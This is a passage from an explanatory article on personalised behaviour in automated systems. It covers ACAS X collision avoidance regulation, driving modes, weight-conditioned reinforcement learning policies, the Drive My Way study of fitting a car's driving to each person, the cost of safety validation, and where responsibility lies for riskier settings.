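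AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (June 2026) reported that Europe had approved ACAS Xa but that no aircraft were using it. In the US, only new aircraft types have to carry it, so a product manager at the manufacturer ACSS expected it to enter service between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress acted. A March 2026 summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee describes a bill that would require aircraft with TCAS to upgrade. According to The Air Current, the FAA would not commit to such a requirement before it had updated the standards.

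In November, Senator Ted Cruz announced a deal on the stalled legislation. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, it would require all planes in busy airspace to broadcast their location, which is not the same as carrying ACAS X. More than ten years after the experts compared those five designs, airline pilots still don't know whether they like the resulting system.

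### A few settings

ACAS X has versions for aeroplanes, helicopters and large drones, and one for operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches, where ordinary alerts would be a nuisance. These versions are designed to suit the aircraft or the task, whereas settings in cars more often reflect personal taste. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, write that automated cars typically offer a few preset modes, such as "sport", "comfort" or "eco", or let people adjust parameters by hand.

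In October 2025, Tesla added a faster profile called Mad Max to its supervised driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, said it was seeking information from the company. The agency also said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws.

A manufacturer that offers a few fixed modes can test each one thoroughly, but each mode bundles several trade-offs. Someone who wants to travel fast but keep a long gap to the car ahead would have to choose between a sport mode that follows too closely and a comfort mode that drives too slowly.

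### Policies that take weights as an input

A slider for each feature would avoid the bundling. Training a separate policy for every slider position is impractical, so designers train a single policy that takes the slider weights as input along with the sensor readings. For each practice run, the software picks random weights, gives them to the policy and rewards it according to those weights. After enough runs, the policy has learned a range of behaviour, and a user can change the weights without retraining it.

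The policy may not respond properly to its sliders. A passenger might turn up comfort and feel no difference, or find that the car now leaves a shorter gap. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this depends on where in training the software combines the goals. They trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with adjustable weights for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. A separate reward with a fixed weight kept the robots on their walking task.

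The learning algorithm first collects rewards, then estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. It uses the advantages to update the policy, but clips them to prevent any one update from changing the policy too much. With cₖ for the weight on goal k, the software can combine the goals at three points:

- Reward level: add up cₖ × (reward for goal k), then estimate one advantage.
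- Advantage level: estimate an advantage for each goal, add up cₖ × (advantage for goal k), then clip.
- Loss level: estimate and clip an advantage for each goal, then add up the results using the same weights.

A fourth method, PCGrad, acts even later, adjusting the updates for different goals where they conflict. If the estimates were perfect, the first two methods would be equivalent apart from any rescaling, because advantages add up in the same way as rewards. Any other differences between them therefore come from how well the software learns.

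In two simulation systems, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, Huang and colleagues increased one weight at a time and measured how much the matching style changed and how much the others did.

| System | Where the goals are combined | Change in the chosen style | Change in the other styles | Ratio | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Reward | **0.454** | 0.285 | 1.61 | **0.761** |
| ProtoMotions | Advantage | 0.232 | **0.108** | **2.16** | 0.409 |
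| ProtoMotions | Loss | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions | PCGrad | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit | Reward | **0.510** | 0.402 | 1.27 | **0.870** |
| MimicKit | Advantage | 0.485 | **0.350** | 1.39 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit | Loss | 0.500 | 0.352 | **1.42** | 0.858 |

Combining the goals later gave more precise control in both systems. In ProtoMotions, however, the robots responded half as strongly and did their walking task much worse, while in MimicKit there was almost no downside. A preliminary check in a driving simulator was also mixed. Combining at the advantage level produced the strongest response, and combining at the loss level had the least effect on other styles. So a designer can't choose a method from these results alone and would have to run the same tests on the actual car.

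Some of the unwanted change comes from conflict between the goals rather than a fault in the policy, since raising one weight lowers the others. For example, a car is working correctly if it gives up some comfort when its passenger asks for speed.

The order of the settings is easier to interpret. In ProtoMotions, the higher setting failed to produce more of the requested style in 15% to 21% of pairs of slider positions, depending on the method. In MimicKit, this happened in 6% to 8% of pairs. Such errors hardly matter for arm swing, but with a slider for a car's following distance, a nervous passenger could ask for a longer gap and get a shorter one.

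### A fit to each person

Drive My Way tries to learn a person's style without asking for any weights. Wang and colleagues had 30 people fill in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. The system has three main parts:

1. One network turns the written profile into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. They train together so that a person's profile ends up close to that person's driving and far from everyone else's.
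2. A general driving model plans a route and speed from the camera image.
3. A further network uses the profile's numbers to adjust the planned speed and steering. During training, it earns more reward the closer its actions are to the person's own.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on 25 of the drivers and held out the other five. They report detailed results for two drivers from each set. They sorted the drivers into clusters by style and counted how often the car's driving fell into the driver's cluster. They also asked ten people to rate, from 1 to 10, how closely the car's driving resembled the driver's. For comparison, they tested a policy that takes weights for speed and comfort as an input.

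| Driver | Right cluster, Drive My Way | Right cluster, weights as input | Similarity, Drive My Way | Similarity, weights as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0.92 | 0.42 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 (in training) | 0.92 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 (new) | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 (new) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The gap is large, but each driver had only 12 test routes, so 0.92 means 11 out of 12. The comparison policy also had only two weights to describe each person.

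A more basic problem is that these scores measure whether the car drives like the person, not whether that person would like the ride.

Passengers can also give the car instructions, such as saying they are tired or late for work. In training, a language model converted each instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, along with limits such as the shortest acceptable time to a collision. Experts then reviewed the weights and limits. An aggressive instruction gets a higher weight on efficiency and a shorter minimum time to a collision, so the passenger's mood can reduce the safety margin.

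With aggressive instructions, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second and completed 67.4% of its test routes successfully. With conservative ones, it averaged 6.2 metres per second and completed 71.6%. In emergency braking, an aggressive instruction cut driver 1's overall driving score from 95 to 84, but driver 4's only from 94 to 93. The same instruction can therefore be riskier for one driver than for another. All of these tests were run in simulation.

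### The cost of validating each policy

A manufacturer has to show that its products are safe, and each additional policy makes this harder. Kim and colleagues, whose PREC method groups similar users, give the example of powered exoskeletons, wearable machines that help people move their legs. The US Food and Drug Administration classes those for medical use as Class II prescription devices with special controls. The requirements include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating these steps for every patient's own policy would be a substantial burden.

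The simulation work grows quickly with the number of policies. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 owners and each driving policy takes 20 minutes to simulate, as an ACAS X design did. A careful designer would also want to test each pairing of policies, because the cars meet each other.

| Approach | Policies | Simulation time | Possible pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared design | 1 | 20 minutes | 1 |
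| Three settings | 3 | 1 hour | 6 |
| One policy per owner | 10,000 | 139 days | About 50 million |

Enough computers might make the simulation time manageable, but clinical trials and road tests can't be sped up that way. A policy that keeps learning would also need new tests after each change.

A single policy that takes weights or a profile as an input has the same problem, because it can behave differently at each setting. A designer can test the extremes and a sample in between, but behaviour can change abruptly as the weights change, so a bad combination could lie between two good ones. It would be more practical to validate a separate safety check once and apply it whatever the passenger has chosen. Limits on the reward, like those in Drive My Way, are weaker because they constrain the training objective without directly restricting the policy's actions.

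### Too little data about each person

Fitting a model to one person also requires enough data from that person. Few car owners would spend an afternoon driving 20 scenarios in a simulator, and PREC's simulated users each had to provide hundreds of labels before separate models outperformed grouping them.

Drive My Way avoids this problem by predicting a new person's style from the questionnaire. But the prediction depends only on the person's profile, so two people with the same profile get the same driving, even if they drive very differently. Someone who drives unusually for their age and experience gets the style predicted for their profile instead of their own. Letting that person correct the car or pick another setting could work better than a longer questionnaire.

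### Who is responsible for a riskier setting?

In its answer about the Mad Max setting, the US road regulator holds the driver responsible. That is partly reasonable, since the driver chose the setting and is supposed to be watching the road. But the driver can't know how often cars crash in each mode unless the manufacturer measures and reports it. The manufacturer also decided which modes to offer. The same reasoning fails for a driverless taxi, because a passenger may press "faster" without being able to see the danger or stop the car.

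Aviation divides the responsibility differently. According to FAA guidance quoted by Maggard, TCAS "does not alter or diminish the pilot's basic authority and responsibility". Yet pilots must follow its resolution advisories, so the equipment has to meet a higher standard. The Air Current reports that systems issuing these advisories cost at least ten times as much as ones that only display traffic or give alerts, because liability concerns lead to stricter certification.

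The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa also ranks failures by severity. It classifies a missing or wrong advisory as "hazardous" and a false one as "major", which is less serious. Every manufacturer must meet the requirements for both, whatever weights the experts preferred in 2015.

Regulators could likewise set a limit on risk and require car manufacturers to show that even their most aggressive setting stays within it. A could then choose Brisk without judging whether it was safe enough to sell.
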